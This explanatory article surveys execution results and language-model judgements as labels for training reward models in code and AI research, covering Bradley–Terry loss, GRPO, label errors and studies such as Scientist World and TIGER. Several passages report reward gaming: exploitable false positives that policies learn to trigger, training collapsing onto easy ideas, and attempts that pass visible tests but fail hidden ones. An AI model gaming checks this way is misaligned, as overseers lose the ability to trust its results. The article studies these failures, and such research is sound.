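# Executed experiment results and AI judgements as labels for training reward models

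## Reward models and where their labels come from

A reward model is trained on labelled examples to give a proposed output a numerical score for how good it is at a given task. Developers use that score to train another model or to pick the best of several outputs. For computer code and machine-learning experiments, the labels can come from running the output and recording what happened, or from a language model that reads the output and judges it.

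In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) had language models suggest changes to a recipe for training a small model to solve mathematics problems. One suggestion was to adjust the mix of easy and hard problems during training, adding harder ones whenever recent performance was strong. Another was to use the model's internal attention weights to find the words in each problem that contributed most to correct answers, and to strengthen the training updates on those words. Si and colleagues ran both. The unmodified recipe reached 48.0% accuracy on a validation set, the difficulty idea reached 64.0%, and the attention idea reached 45.2%. A language model judging only from the descriptions could reasonably have preferred the attention idea, because it sounds more like a research contribution.

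The winning proposal also called for "proven" hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), so its 64.0% is the result of the whole proposal, not of the difficulty idea alone.

The *policy* is the model being trained to produce code, ideas or experiments. A *preference pair* is two outputs for the same task, with a label marking which is better. An *execution label* is based on what happened when code or an experiment ran, as recorded in the *execution log* of commands, errors, metrics and exit status. A *judge label* comes from a language model that reads an output without running it. Each run has a *seed*, a number that fixes its random choices. Repeating a run with different seeds shows how much the result varies by chance. A run that supports neither success nor failure gets an *uncertain label*, and *masking* keeps such an example in the data but gives its label no weight.

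A model produces judge labels by following a prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) reprints a well-known one, with instructions to act as an impartial judge, weigh qualities such as accuracy and depth, ignore the order and length of the answers, and finish with a verdict of A, B or tie. Execution labels come from a fixed check, such as a test suite or a measured score. When such a check computes the reward in training, researchers call it a *verifiable reward*.

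### From labels to a score

Most reward models learn from preference pairs by way of the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write r(x,y) for the score that the reward model gives output y on task x, y⁺ for the preferred output and y⁻ for the other. The model takes the probability that y⁺ wins to be σ(r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training then minimises

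loss = −log σ(r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻))

Suppose the reward model scores the difficulty idea 2.0 and the attention idea 0.5. The gap is 1.5, so the model gives the difficulty idea a probability of σ(1.5), or about 0.82, of being the winner, and the loss is 0.20. If a judge had labelled the pair the other way round, the gap would be −1.5 and the loss 1.70. The size of the correction is one minus the probability the model gives to the labelled winner, so it is 0.18 with the right label and 0.82 with the wrong one. On this pair, which the model already ranks correctly, a wrong label therefore produces a correction about four and a half times as large as a right one.

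The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between scores. Adding ten to every score leaves it unchanged, so the scores have no natural threshold above which an output works. *CodeScaler* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) addresses this in a reward model for code. The loss doesn't guarantee that broken code gets the lowest score, so the paper converts the scores to positive numbers and assigns 0 to any program that fails a syntax check.

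The alternative is to label each output on its own, as a pass or a fail. The reward model then returns a probability p that the output is good, the label z is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and the cross-entropy loss is

loss = −[z log p + (1 − z) log(1 − p)]

With p = 0.8, the loss is 0.22 if the output passes and 1.61 if it fails. Computing it doesn't require a second output for comparison. In the version Lambert treats as standard, the loss applies at every token (word fragment) of the output, and each token gets the output's final pass or fail label.

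Neither loss depends on where the label came from. Lambert points out that a model trained on pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer is still an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. The two runs above could enter training as one pair (64.0 beats 45.2) or as a pass and a fail against the 48.0% baseline. Both forms discard the margin. Another proposal that Si and colleagues ran reached 49.4%, and as a win over the baseline it counts as much as the 64.0% run. The Llama 2 team put a margin back into the Bradley–Terry loss, but the Llama 3 team dropped it after seeing diminishing gains.

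### Three uses of a run

Training can use the result of a run in three ways, which are easy to confuse because they are described in the same words.

The simplest method is direct reward, which uses no reward model. A machine runs the policy's proposal, and the measured result goes straight back to the policy as its reward. Si and colleagues trained a proposal-writing model this way on the mathematics recipe. The reward was the validation accuracy each proposal reached, or 0 if its code failed to run. Each round ran 256 proposals in parallel on 256 GPUs, which partly explains why people look for methods that need less compute.

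Results can instead become labels for a reward model, which then scores outputs that nobody has run. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of competing methods from conference papers and labelled each pair by which method won on more benchmarks. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and gave it a tool for finding related papers. The system picked the winner in 77% of 1,585 test pairs. They suggest using it as a reward model for systems that generate research ideas. For code, Zhu and colleagues paired solutions that passed every test with solutions that failed at least one, and trained a reward model called CodeScaler on the pairs. They then used its scores to train a policy without running tests.

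The remaining use is to train a reasoning judge by reinforcement learning. A language model reads two outputs, writes out its reasoning and names a winner, and it is rewarded if its choice matches the recorded result. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, did this for research ideas with results from public leaderboards, giving +3 for a right prediction and −3 for a wrong one. They also trained a plain predictor, which outputs only the winner, on labels from the same dataset. A prediction counted as correct only if it was right with the two ideas in either order, so guessing would score 25%. The plain predictor got 77.1% and the reasoning judge 71.35%. On leaderboards outside language processing, both did much worse, and the judge scored higher than the plain predictor, at 48.37% to 45.67%.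 Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, trained a general-purpose judge in a similar way, with a reward for being right in both orders. Their labels came from known answers to mathematics problems and from deliberately degraded chat replies, not from experiments.

When people confuse direct reward with judge training, it is usually because both count as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Direct reward applies the check to the proposal itself, whereas judge training applies it to a prediction about the proposal. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), a study in which human researchers carried out ideas written by people and by models, also lists reward models trained on past outcomes separately from outcomes used directly as rewards in reinforcement learning.

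This section covers reward models and reasoning judges, which both need labels that could come from executed experiments or AI judgements. Much of the evidence still comes from studies that use the label directly as the policy's reward. These include experiments that deliberately corrupt labels to see what the policy learns, such as the Python programming experiments in *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026).

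### Group-relative policy optimisation

Much of this reinforcement learning uses group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model in training writes a group of outputs for one task, a check or a reward model scores each of them, and the algorithm compares each reward with the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / (std(r) + ε)

Here rᵢ is the reward of output i, the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Aᵢ is the *advantage*. Training makes every token of an output more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative, with a limit on how far one update can go. If the policy writes four programs and only one passes its tests, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the passing program gets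 an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. If all four pass or all four fail, every advantage is 0 and the policy learns nothing from the group. Dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to tasks that the policy nearly always passes or nearly always fails, and the Dr. GRPO variant leaves that step out. Gupta and Joshi (2026) conclude in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, that GRPO amplifies whatever the check accepts, including incorrect outputs that pass.

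### Two kinds of wrong label

A *false positive* is a bad output labelled good, and a *false negative* is a good output labelled bad. The false-positive rate is the share of bad outputs that get a good label. The false-negative rate is the share of good outputs that get a bad one. The *Youden index* combines them:

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

J is 1 for a perfect labeller and 0 for one whose labels are unrelated to output quality. A negative J means that bad outputs get good labels more often than good outputs do.

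Suppose a test suite passes 10% of incorrect programs and rejects 30% of correct ones. Then J = 1 − 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.6. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, a correct program receives 0.7 on average and an incorrect one 0.1, and J is the difference between these averages. Out of 1,000 programs, half of them correct, the suite passes 350 correct and 50 incorrect ones.

If the task is harder and only 100 of the 1,000 programs are correct, the same error rates still give a J of 0.6. But the suite now passes 70 correct programs and 90 incorrect ones, so most of its passes are wrong. Yet its accuracy rises from 80% to 88%, and a suite that failed every program would reach 90% with a J of 0. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor measure of a labeller when good outputs are rare, as they tend to be in research.

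Rad and colleagues show that when errors are random, the sign of J determines whether training moves the policy towards good outputs or away from them. But J gives accidental false positives the same weight as *exploitable errors*, which are false positives that the policy can learn to trigger.

### What "reliable" can mean

The question is when execution labels, judge labels or a mixture of the two give the most reliable signal for training on code and on research ideas. "Reliable" may mean that the labels agree with the truth, which is what J measures, that the same labeller would give the same output the same label again, or that training on the labels produces a better policy. In practice, labels that are reliable in one of these senses are sometimes unreliable in another.

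A judge can easily be repeatable without being accurate. One that always prefers the first answer is perfectly repeatable but, on shuffled pairs, right only half the time. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judge models on general benchmarks, across 541,000 judgements, and found that high test–retest reliability often hid severe position bias. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) edited texts in four domains, sometimes changing the quality being judged and sometimes only the style. Judges that were steady under the style edits scored 0.945 for steadiness but only 0.319 for responding to changes in the quality being judged.

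AI judges can also give different verdicts when they judge the same item again. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that, across 29 tasks, it took an average of 11 votes for the majority to have a 95% chance of matching the judge's own 50-vote verdict. More votes make the verdict more repeatable, but it may still be wrong. Repeatability and correctness are separate for execution labels too. A fixed test suite can pass the same faulty program every time, while a training experiment can give a different score with each seed and still be right on average. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) splits judge reliability into four parts. Besides these two, it considers whether different judges make independent errors and whether anyone can audit the procedure.

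A more accurate reward model does not always train a better policy. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four language models on general chat prompts with 13 reward models, and used a separate reward model as a stand-in for the truth. The correlation between a reward model's ranking accuracy and the improvement it produced stayed below 0.4, and in some settings it was negative. This is partly because many errors concern outputs that the policy almost never writes or that score below its average anyway, so they have little effect. Some errors even help. In one simulation, the best output was worth 1, a mediocre but more common one 0.8, and everything else −1. With correct rewards, the policy shifted towards the mediocre output and stalled there. When the mediocre output was wrongly scored −1, the policy moved directly to the best one.

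A reward model's accuracy matters more for some uses than for others. Scores on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, strongly predict how well a reward model picks the best of several finished outputs. For reinforcement learning, the result also depends on whether the policy and the reward model descend from the same base model. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that reward models trained the policy poorly if they scored well on other models' outputs but badly on the policy's own. It also found that training with a learned reward model can work better than training with the true reward, at least early on.

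Similarly, CodeScaler, a reward model for code, learned from test results but worked better than them as a reward in one experiment. Zhu and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter policy on the same problems with each reward. It averaged 43.35 on four coding benchmarks with CodeScaler's scores and 39.12 with the test results. They attribute the difference to CodeScaler's graded scores, which can rank programs that receive the same pass/fail result.

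## The case for labels from experiments that were run

The argument for taking labels from executed experiments is that what matters about a research idea is whether it works. Running the experiment measures this, while someone who has only read the proposal has to guess.

David Silver and Richard Sutton, two reinforcement learning researchers, make a similar argument about AI agents in general. According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, they think agents should learn from measurable signals such as heart rates and test results, and from human feedback only where it reflects what an action led to, such as how a cake tastes. By that standard, an expert's opinion is a well-grounded label only when the expert is judging a finished experiment rather than its proposal.

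### Is "it works" the right target?

Some researchers doubt that any single number can measure good research. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) calls research an underspecified problem and says a reward for its broad goal is hard, if not impossible, to define. The project therefore trained its agents on the narrower task of replicating papers, where it is easier to check that the scores agree with human opinion. Si and colleagues rewarded only effectiveness in their own experiments, and suggest adding novelty and interestingness. They also didn't test whether ideas that succeed in a small experiment still succeed at a larger scale or on other data.

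Expert reviewers seem to care about results, among other qualities. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, reviewers scored finished projects overall and on several separate qualities. The overall score correlated with effectiveness at 0.65, excitement at 0.77 and novelty at 0.62. So judging an idea by whether it works is safe when the problem has an agreed target, such as reaching the lowest loss in a fixed training time. For open-ended research, it captures only part of what people want from an idea.

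### How much can a reader tell from the proposal?

*The Ideation-Execution Gap* reports an experiment in which 43 researchers carried out ideas that experts had already scored as proposals. Each researcher was given one idea about prompting language models, chosen at random within their preferred topics. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. The researchers could change details such as datasets and baselines but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours each and handed in their code and a four-page paper. Then 58 expert reviewers, who didn't know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects.

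These are the average scores, out of 10, before and after execution:

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures as proposals, but lower on all four after people had tried them. Their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on every measure. The study establishes that the AI ideas lost their initial advantage, but the final human lead is less certain because it isn't statistically significant when each idea counts once.

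If a developer had built preference pairs from the proposal scores, each with one human idea and one AI idea, the AI idea would usually have won. A reward model trained on those pairs would have learned to favour a style of proposal that led to no better results.

Within each group, the scores before execution were also poor predictors of the scores after it. For effectiveness, the correlation was 0.17 among AI ideas and 0.02 among human ideas. For excitement among AI ideas, it was −0.32. With 24 ideas, a correlation must be at least about 0.40 in either direction to be distinguishable from zero at the 5% level, so the experts may have had modest skill that this study was too small to detect.

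The reviewers' comments help to explain the gap. Reviewers of proposals often scored them on the assumption that the method would work. One wrote that the outcome was "pretty hard to predict" and that the idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded. Reviewers of finished projects could see the results, and they also noticed missing baselines, poor metrics and high running costs, which reviewers of the proposals had almost entirely overlooked. The result held when the organisers left out six AI ideas whose planned human evaluations had been cut because they would have cost too much, a change that could have caused some of the drop.

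The study measured outcomes by expert review, though, not by a pass/fail run. For the effectiveness score, reviewers read the paper and the code and rated how far the method beat established baselines. The study therefore shows that experts change their minds when they see results, but not that a metric alone would make a better label than the judgement of an expert who has seen it. It also covers only prompting ideas, and its reviewers were people, whereas judge labels come from language models.

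A proposal contains some information about its outcome. The predictor that Wen and colleagues trained on past results picked the better of two methods 77% of the time, so "has to guess" is also a little too strong.

### What does a run measure?

At about 100 hours per idea, people can't supply thousands of labels. Si and colleagues built an automated executor that takes ideas written in plain language and returns a score for each. It has three parts:

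1. The *implementer* sends the idea and the existing code to a language model, which writes ten candidate code changes in parallel. If a change doesn't fit the existing code, the model sees the error log and revises the change, up to twice. The first change that fits goes forward.
2. The *scheduler* collects the modified code, works out what hardware it needs and prepares a job.
3. The *worker* runs the job on GPUs and uploads the metrics and the execution log. If the code crashes, the worker stops.

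They used it on two research problems. One was the mathematics recipe described earlier, where the score is the highest validation accuracy reached within a fixed training time. The other was nanoGPT, an open-source recipe for training a small language model from scratch. Each nanoGPT run lasted 25 minutes on eight GPUs, and the reward was one divided by the validation loss, which measures how badly the model predicts unseen text. The unmodified recipe had a loss of 3.255, giving a reward of about 0.307.

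Si and colleagues asked several models for 50 ideas each. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet implemented its own ideas, 84% produced a valid result on the mathematics problem and 90% on nanoGPT. When GPT-5 implemented the same ideas, the figures fell to 42% and 78%. An execution label therefore applies to an idea together with its implementation. Human execution has this problem too. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, reviewers rated the projects' faithfulness to the original ideas at about 6.5 out of 10.

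The best of Sonnet's 50 ideas reached 60.4% on the mathematics problem, against 48.0% for the unmodified recipe. On nanoGPT, the best of Claude 4.5 Opus's ideas lowered the loss from 3.255 to 3.237. The best result in a batch reflects luck as well as quality, and the typical idea did much worse. In a longer search on the mathematics problem, Si and colleagues sorted each model's ideas into hyperparameter changes and new algorithms, and the average accuracies of these groups ranged from 44.4% to 48.4%. Most kinds of idea did worse on average than changing nothing, which is a good argument for running ideas to test them.

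The longer search also shows that models can use the results. In each round, the model received earlier ideas with their scores, then wrote both variations on the successful ones and new ideas. Within ten rounds, the search reached 69.4% on the mathematics problem, slightly above the 68.8% of the best student in a Stanford course that set the same task. On nanoGPT, it cut the time needed to reach a target loss from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, although the human record was 2.1 minutes.

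Failed runs received a reward of zero, but most failures came from complicated changes or from ideas that needed software missing from the test environment. A zero therefore often meant that the implementer could not carry out the idea, and Si and colleagues acknowledge that this adds noise to the reward.

### Training settles on easy ideas

The main difficulty with execution labels appeared when Si and colleagues used them as rewards to train the open model Qwen3-30B with GRPO. The average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 on the mathematics problem and from 0.194 to 0.246 on nanoGPT, but the best ideas did not improve from one round to the next. This is a problem for research, where one breakthrough is more valuable than many safe ideas that do slightly better than before.

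Even the rise in the average may be due to fewer crashes rather than better ideas, because crashed runs count as zeros. Those zeros are also part of the reason the averages stay below the scores of the unmodified recipes. If the mathematics ideas that ran successfully always averaged 0.45, an increase in the share of successful runs from 56% to 76% would account for the whole improvement.

Ideas that followed longer reasoning crashed more often, and the policy's reasoning became much shorter during training. On nanoGPT, the policy settled on two easy changes, swapping one standard normalisation layer for another and averaging the model's weights over recent checkpoints. These made up 51 of 128 ideas in the first round and 119 of 128 in the last.

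GRPO maximises the average reward. Suppose a safe idea always scores 0.50, and a risky one scores 0.60 three times in ten and otherwise crashes and scores 0. Their averages are 0.50 and 0.18, so training moves the policy towards the safe idea. But a researcher who can run ten ideas and keep the best should prefer the risky kind, because there is a 97% chance that at least one of the ten scores 0.60.

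Si and colleagues tried three fixes on the mathematics problem. They put earlier ideas and results into the prompt, gave a bonus for longer outputs, and penalised ideas that shared many words with those of the previous round. The bonus kept the reasoning long and the penalty kept the wording varied. However, none of the three fixes clearly improved the rewards, and the team stopped the runs early.

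A more promising fix is to change what training maximises. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, trained a model on one problem at a time and kept only the best solution it found. They replaced the average reward with

J = log E[e^(βR)]

where R is the reward, E is the average over the model's attempts, and β sets how much the top rewards count. The exponential makes a high reward count for far more than a middling one. In the example above, the safe idea still wins when β is small, but the risky one wins once β is above about 12. Too large a β makes early training unstable, so they adjusted it as training went on. They also let the model start from its earlier solutions, with a bonus for those it had rarely built on.

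The problems came from mathematics, GPU programming, programming contests and biology. In one GPU competition, the method produced code that ran in 2,198 microseconds on an A100 chip, compared with 4,531 for the best human entry. This is encouraging for execution rewards, but these problems can be scored quickly and automatically, while experiments that train a model are slower and depend more on chance. *CURIO* (2026) also cautions that a larger β in the objective may reduce exploration of directions that score badly now but could lead to better results later.

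Learning from recorded outcomes did not prevent the collapse in *REI* (Zou, Feng and colleagues, 2026), and the collapse was worse with more accurate reward models. *REI* trained a policy to propose improvements to a commercial recommender system, with rewards from a model that had learned from the results of past code changes. Three versions of the reward model ranked pairs of ideas correctly 55%, 67% and 83% of the time, and the policy's most common family of methods made up 49.1%, 58.8% and 62.5% of its ideas respectively. The wording of the ideas stayed almost as varied as before, which may be why a penalty on shared words did so little for Si and colleagues.

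Zou and colleagues respond by correcting the rewards:

corrected reward = rᵢ − b · s · φ(cᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the idea's reward, s is the standard deviation of the rewards in its group, and b sets the strength of the correction. The term φ(cᵢ) is how far the average reward of the idea's family is above or below that of other families, in standard deviations. The correction therefore lowers the reward of ideas from families that usually score well, but the best idea from each family in the group keeps its full reward. On a benchmark built from nanoGPT records, the average share of the most common family was 33.5% with the correction and 62.1% with plain GRPO.

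They also had a coding agent implement the recommender ideas and ran them. The policy's top-ranked idea reduced the loss in 68% of cases without the correction and 69% with it. At least one of its top three ideas reduced the loss in 79% of cases without the correction and 83% with it. For human experts, the figures were 32% for the top idea and 49% for the top three. The correction helps more when developers can try several ideas, as expected of a method that protects variety.

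### Scientist World: training only on measured outcomes

*Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists* (Lu, Konan and Liu, 2026) presents Scientist World, the fullest attempt to put the case for execution labels into practice. It was built from 1,000 machine-learning papers. For each one, AI agents reproduced the paper's method, wrote a description of the problem and set up tests that could be run on any new method. Other models then tried to beat the reproduced method, sometimes with access to its code and sometimes with only the problem description.

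Different papers use different metrics, so Lu and colleagues converted the results to a common scale:

score = 100 × Σ w·δ / (σ·b)

For each metric, δ is the improvement over the paper's method, w is the metric's weight, and σ is the standard deviation of the improvements that a fixed group of frontier models achieved on it. The sum runs over all the metrics, and b is the typical size of the group's total on that paper. For example, if a paper's only metric is accuracy, σ is 4 points and b is 0.8, a new method that gains 2 points scores 100 × (2/4)/0.8, or about 63. A method that only matches the paper scores 0, and a score of about 100 is typical of the frontier group.

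The finished attempts supplied 1,500 scored ideas for training. For 777 of them, the reward was the score on a hidden test set. For the other 723, Lu and colleagues subtracted the gap between the visible and hidden scores, to penalise overfitting, and gave the result half the weight. They then standardised the rewards within each paper and type of attempt, so that each idea was rewarded only relative to other ideas for the same task. They deliberately left out all rewards based on a language model's judgement.

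In the first stage of training, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, learned to imitate 1,000 examples of reasoning and ideas from the recorded attempts. In the second, it was trained with GRPO on the 1,500 scored ideas, with no new experiments. For the test, the original model and the versions from after each stage each supplied one idea for each of ten unseen papers, and GPT-5.6 Sol implemented all thirty.

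| | Original model | After imitation | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median score | 41.2 | 83.9 | 106.3 |
| Mean score | 51.5 | 62.8 | 89.9 |

After training, the small model's ideas performed about as well as the frontier group's. Measured rewards can explain only the second stage's gains of 22 points in the median and 27 in the mean, because the first stage trains the model to copy attempts by stronger models. Ten ideas per stage is a small sample, and results became more spread out with training. The results also depend on the implementer, since even the untrained model's ideas usually beat the papers' own methods when GPT-5.6 Sol carried them out.

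Lu and colleagues showed that training on measured outcomes can improve research ideas. They didn't train a comparison model on judge labels, so their result doesn't show whether judge labels would have done as well for less money.

### Cost and narrow metrics

Execution labels are expensive. Researchers in *The Ideation-Execution Gap* earned $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, or about $2,700 per idea before computing costs and reviews. Si and colleagues automated this work, but one round of training on nanoGPT took 1,024 GPUs.

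Proponents reply that most experiments can be much smaller. Building an environment in Scientist World used a median of 0.4 GPU-hours per paper, because the agents shrank the original experiments. In the example that Lu and colleagues describe in detail, the agents cut the ImageNet image dataset to 50 classes and used a smaller network. The score from running an idea can also be reused to train any number of models, as the scores for the 1,500 ideas were. Where checking a solution takes little computing, the whole process is cheap. Yuksekgonul and colleagues put the cost of a training run with 25,600 attempts at about $500, or roughly two cents per attempt.

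These replies work best for inexpensive research. Lu and colleagues chose their 1,000 papers partly for low computing needs, but an attempt at one of their problems could still use up to 30 GPU-hours. A policy trained on such labels learns what works in small experiments. For research that only shows its value at a large scale, developers either pay for large runs or rely on a prediction, such as one from a reward model trained on past results.

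The other common complaint is that a run measures something too narrow, so a policy will raise the number without improving the research. Scientist World addresses this by using an average of 32 metrics per environment, half of them hidden from the model working on the problem. Written rules forbid winning through a larger model or extra data, and if a paper is about a trade-off, the score covers both sides. In 8% of the attempts to improve an existing method, and 5% of those that started from scratch, the result was better on the visible tests but worse on the hidden ones. A label based on the visible tests alone would have counted those attempts as successes.

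More metrics make a score harder to game, but they all still measure improvement on the paper's own problem. An idea that explains why a method works, or shows that a whole approach is a dead end, would score zero or less.

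## The case for labels written by a language model

A language model can judge a research idea from its description alone, so it can label an idea even when an experiment would cost too much or no metric measures what makes the idea good.

A language model can also write many labels in a few calls. In *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (Yang and Shi, 2026), GPT-6 Astra took only 34 calls to answer 1,018 questions about how design choices interact in neural networks.

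Some research can't be labelled by execution. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) point out in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* that most science doesn't fit into a software environment, and that letting a model learn medicine by trial and error would be wasteful and possibly unethical. They compare judge labels to the criticism an academic adviser gives a student's plan before anyone carries it out.

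A judge's score can also reflect novelty, importance and clarity, so an idea that explains why a method works can score highly. Unlike an execution label, the score doesn't depend on who implements the idea.

Judge labels don't have to be perfect either. Goel and colleagues argue that scores only need to point in the right direction for training to work. Rad and colleagues showed that this is correct if the errors are random and J is positive, but many of judges' errors are systematic.

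### From a prompt to a preference pair

A language model judge assigns labels using criteria set out in a prompt. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to score research ideas from 0 to 100 on novelty, significance, plausibility, feasibility, expected effectiveness and excitement. The models scored novelty twice, with and without a literature review, so each idea received seven scores and a total out of 700. The prompt included instructions to assess the contribution and ignore persuasive wording.

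The alternative to scoring ideas is to show the model two of them and ask which is better. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried both methods when they compared AI judges with scientists. Their scoring prompt described what a 1, a 5 and a 9 meant for each quality, while their comparison prompt allowed only the answers "left" and "right".

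Judges that compare two ideas often favour one position. The usual remedy is to ask again with the ideas swapped, and to accept the verdict only if the same idea wins both times. If the verdict flips, the developer can call the pair a tie, drop it or mask it. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used this double test on models that predicted which of two papers had more citations. The small model Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 5.3% before training, far below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that it mostly chose by position. (Citations and peer-review scores are a third source of labels, and Tong and colleagues built 720,341 preference pairs from citation counts.)

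Scores are often tied or nearly tied. When Gu and colleagues tested their reward models, they treated totals within about five points of each other as equal, because a gap that small means little on a 700-point scale. Bao and colleagues left ties out of training because their reward model was more accurate without them.

The next step is to turn scores into preference pairs. Five scored ideas make ten possible pairs, but using all of them can do harm. If A beats B and B beats C, the pair of A and C adds no information. When Bao and colleagues included such pairs, their reward model got about 90% of the training pairs right but less than 60% of new ones. They therefore kept only neighbouring pairs from each ranking. They also added the strength of the preference to the Bradley–Terry loss:

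loss = −log σ(Δ − λm)

Here Δ is how much higher the reward model scores the preferred idea, m is the gap between the two ideas' ratings, and λ sets how much that gap counts. Suppose Δ is 2 and λ is 1. The loss is 0.31 if the ratings are 6 and 5 but 1.31 if they are 8 and 5, so training pushes the two scores further apart when the ratings differ more.

GRPO needs a numerical reward for each idea rather than a preference between two ideas. Tong and colleagues therefore compare every idea in a group with every other and use each idea's share of wins as its reward. A group of eight ideas takes 28 comparisons, and an idea that wins five of its seven comparisons gets a reward of 0.71.

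Besides position bias, Rajwal, Das and Ghosal (2026), in *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?*, list a preference for long answers and for conventional ideas. Developers can limit length, as Goel and colleagues did. To reduce the effect of polished prose, Gu and colleagues had another model rewrite each idea in plain language before the reward model scored it. This seems to have helped a little. In 45 of 76 comparisons, the judge used as the training target preferred ideas from the full method to ideas from a version without rewriting.

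### Whose taste do the labels record?

Even a carefully made label reflects one judge's preferences. Gu and colleagues collected ratings of the same 2,000 research ideas from two PhD researchers and three language models (GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5). The ideas were responses to 400 real research requests, mostly about AI, with some from fields such as the life sciences and economics. The researchers gave each idea one overall rating from −2 to 2.

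Gu and colleagues then trained five reward models from the same base model, one on each rater's labels. They tested every reward model on every rater's preferences, using 80 requests held out of training. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each reward model ordered the same way as that row's rater, where guessing would score 50. Each column shows whose labels trained the reward model.

| Predicting | Trained on Terra | Trained on Gemini | Trained on Haiku | Trained on PhD 1 | Trained on PhD 2 |
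|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terra | 77.4 | 76.0 | 76.8 | 67.3 | 59.9 |
| Gemini | 83.6 | 91.9 | 91.3 | 71.1 | 60.3 |
| Haiku | 82.7 | 90.7 | 91.7 | 71.7 | 60.0 |
| PhD 1 | 67.1 | 60.5 | 54.4 | 76.6 | 74.7 |
| PhD 2 | 62.0 | 53.0 | 45.8 | 74.6 | 80.0 |

The reward model trained on Haiku's ratings predicted Gemini's preferences almost as well as the one trained on Gemini's own, but it was barely better than guessing for PhD 1 and slightly worse for PhD 2. Each researcher's reward model predicted the other researcher's preferences about 75% of the time. Of the language models, Terra came closest to the researchers.

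The gap is systematic, because careless ratings would be hard to predict from another model's ratings and these were easy to predict. It could reflect a difference of taste or an error that the language models share. Nobody ran the 2,000 ideas, so there are no results to show which group chose better.

Part of the gap may also come from the design of the study. The researchers said how much they liked an idea, while the language models scored it on named qualities, and those scores were added up. The reward models trained on the language models' ratings also had a literature review as input, while those trained on the researchers' judgements did not. The study used only two researchers, who can't represent researchers in general.

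When a researcher and an AI judge disagree, which one is right depends on what the label is meant to measure. If it measures whether a researcher would want to pursue an idea, the researcher's answer is correct by definition. If it measures whether the idea would work, either could be right. In both cases, agreement between AI judges is weak evidence that people would agree with them, and a panel of Gemini and Haiku would add little to using one of them alone.

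Gu and colleagues then trained a small policy for each rater. PhD 1 preferred the policy's ideas to GPT-4.1's in 19 of 30 comparisons and PhD 2 in 17 of 30, but either result could be due to chance. The reward also included penalties from a general-purpose AI judge for faults such as misrepresenting earlier work. In the version trained for Terra, these penalties mattered more than the reward for matching personal taste. Terra preferred the full method to one without the penalties in 69 of 76 comparisons, and to one without the taste reward in 51 of 76.

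### How closely do judges match scientists?

Bao and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, in fields outside machine learning. They invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to rate hypotheses that AI models had written about the research questions in their own papers. The models received each paper's background and question but not its hypotheses. In all, 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and willingness to pursue the idea.

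Three AI judges then rated the same hypotheses for the first three qualities on the same nine-point scale. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.35 or lower with the scientists' ratings on each quality. Most of their scores fell just above the middle of the scale, and telling them to use the extremes made little difference.

On 5,000 pairs where a scientist had preferred one hypothesis, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the scientist's choice the higher novelty score only 30% of the time. It often gave both hypotheses the same score, although the test pairs contained no ties, so the low figure doesn't show a bias toward unoriginal ideas. Its accuracy rose to 53% when it was prompted to choose the more novel hypothesis directly. With direct comparison, o4-mini Deep Research, the best of the three judges, reached between 59% and 61% on each quality.

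But the direct comparisons were unstable. Swapping the two hypotheses changed the verdicts considerably, and so did asking whether B was worse instead of whether A was better. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the form of the question. All three judges date from 2025, and newer models may do better.

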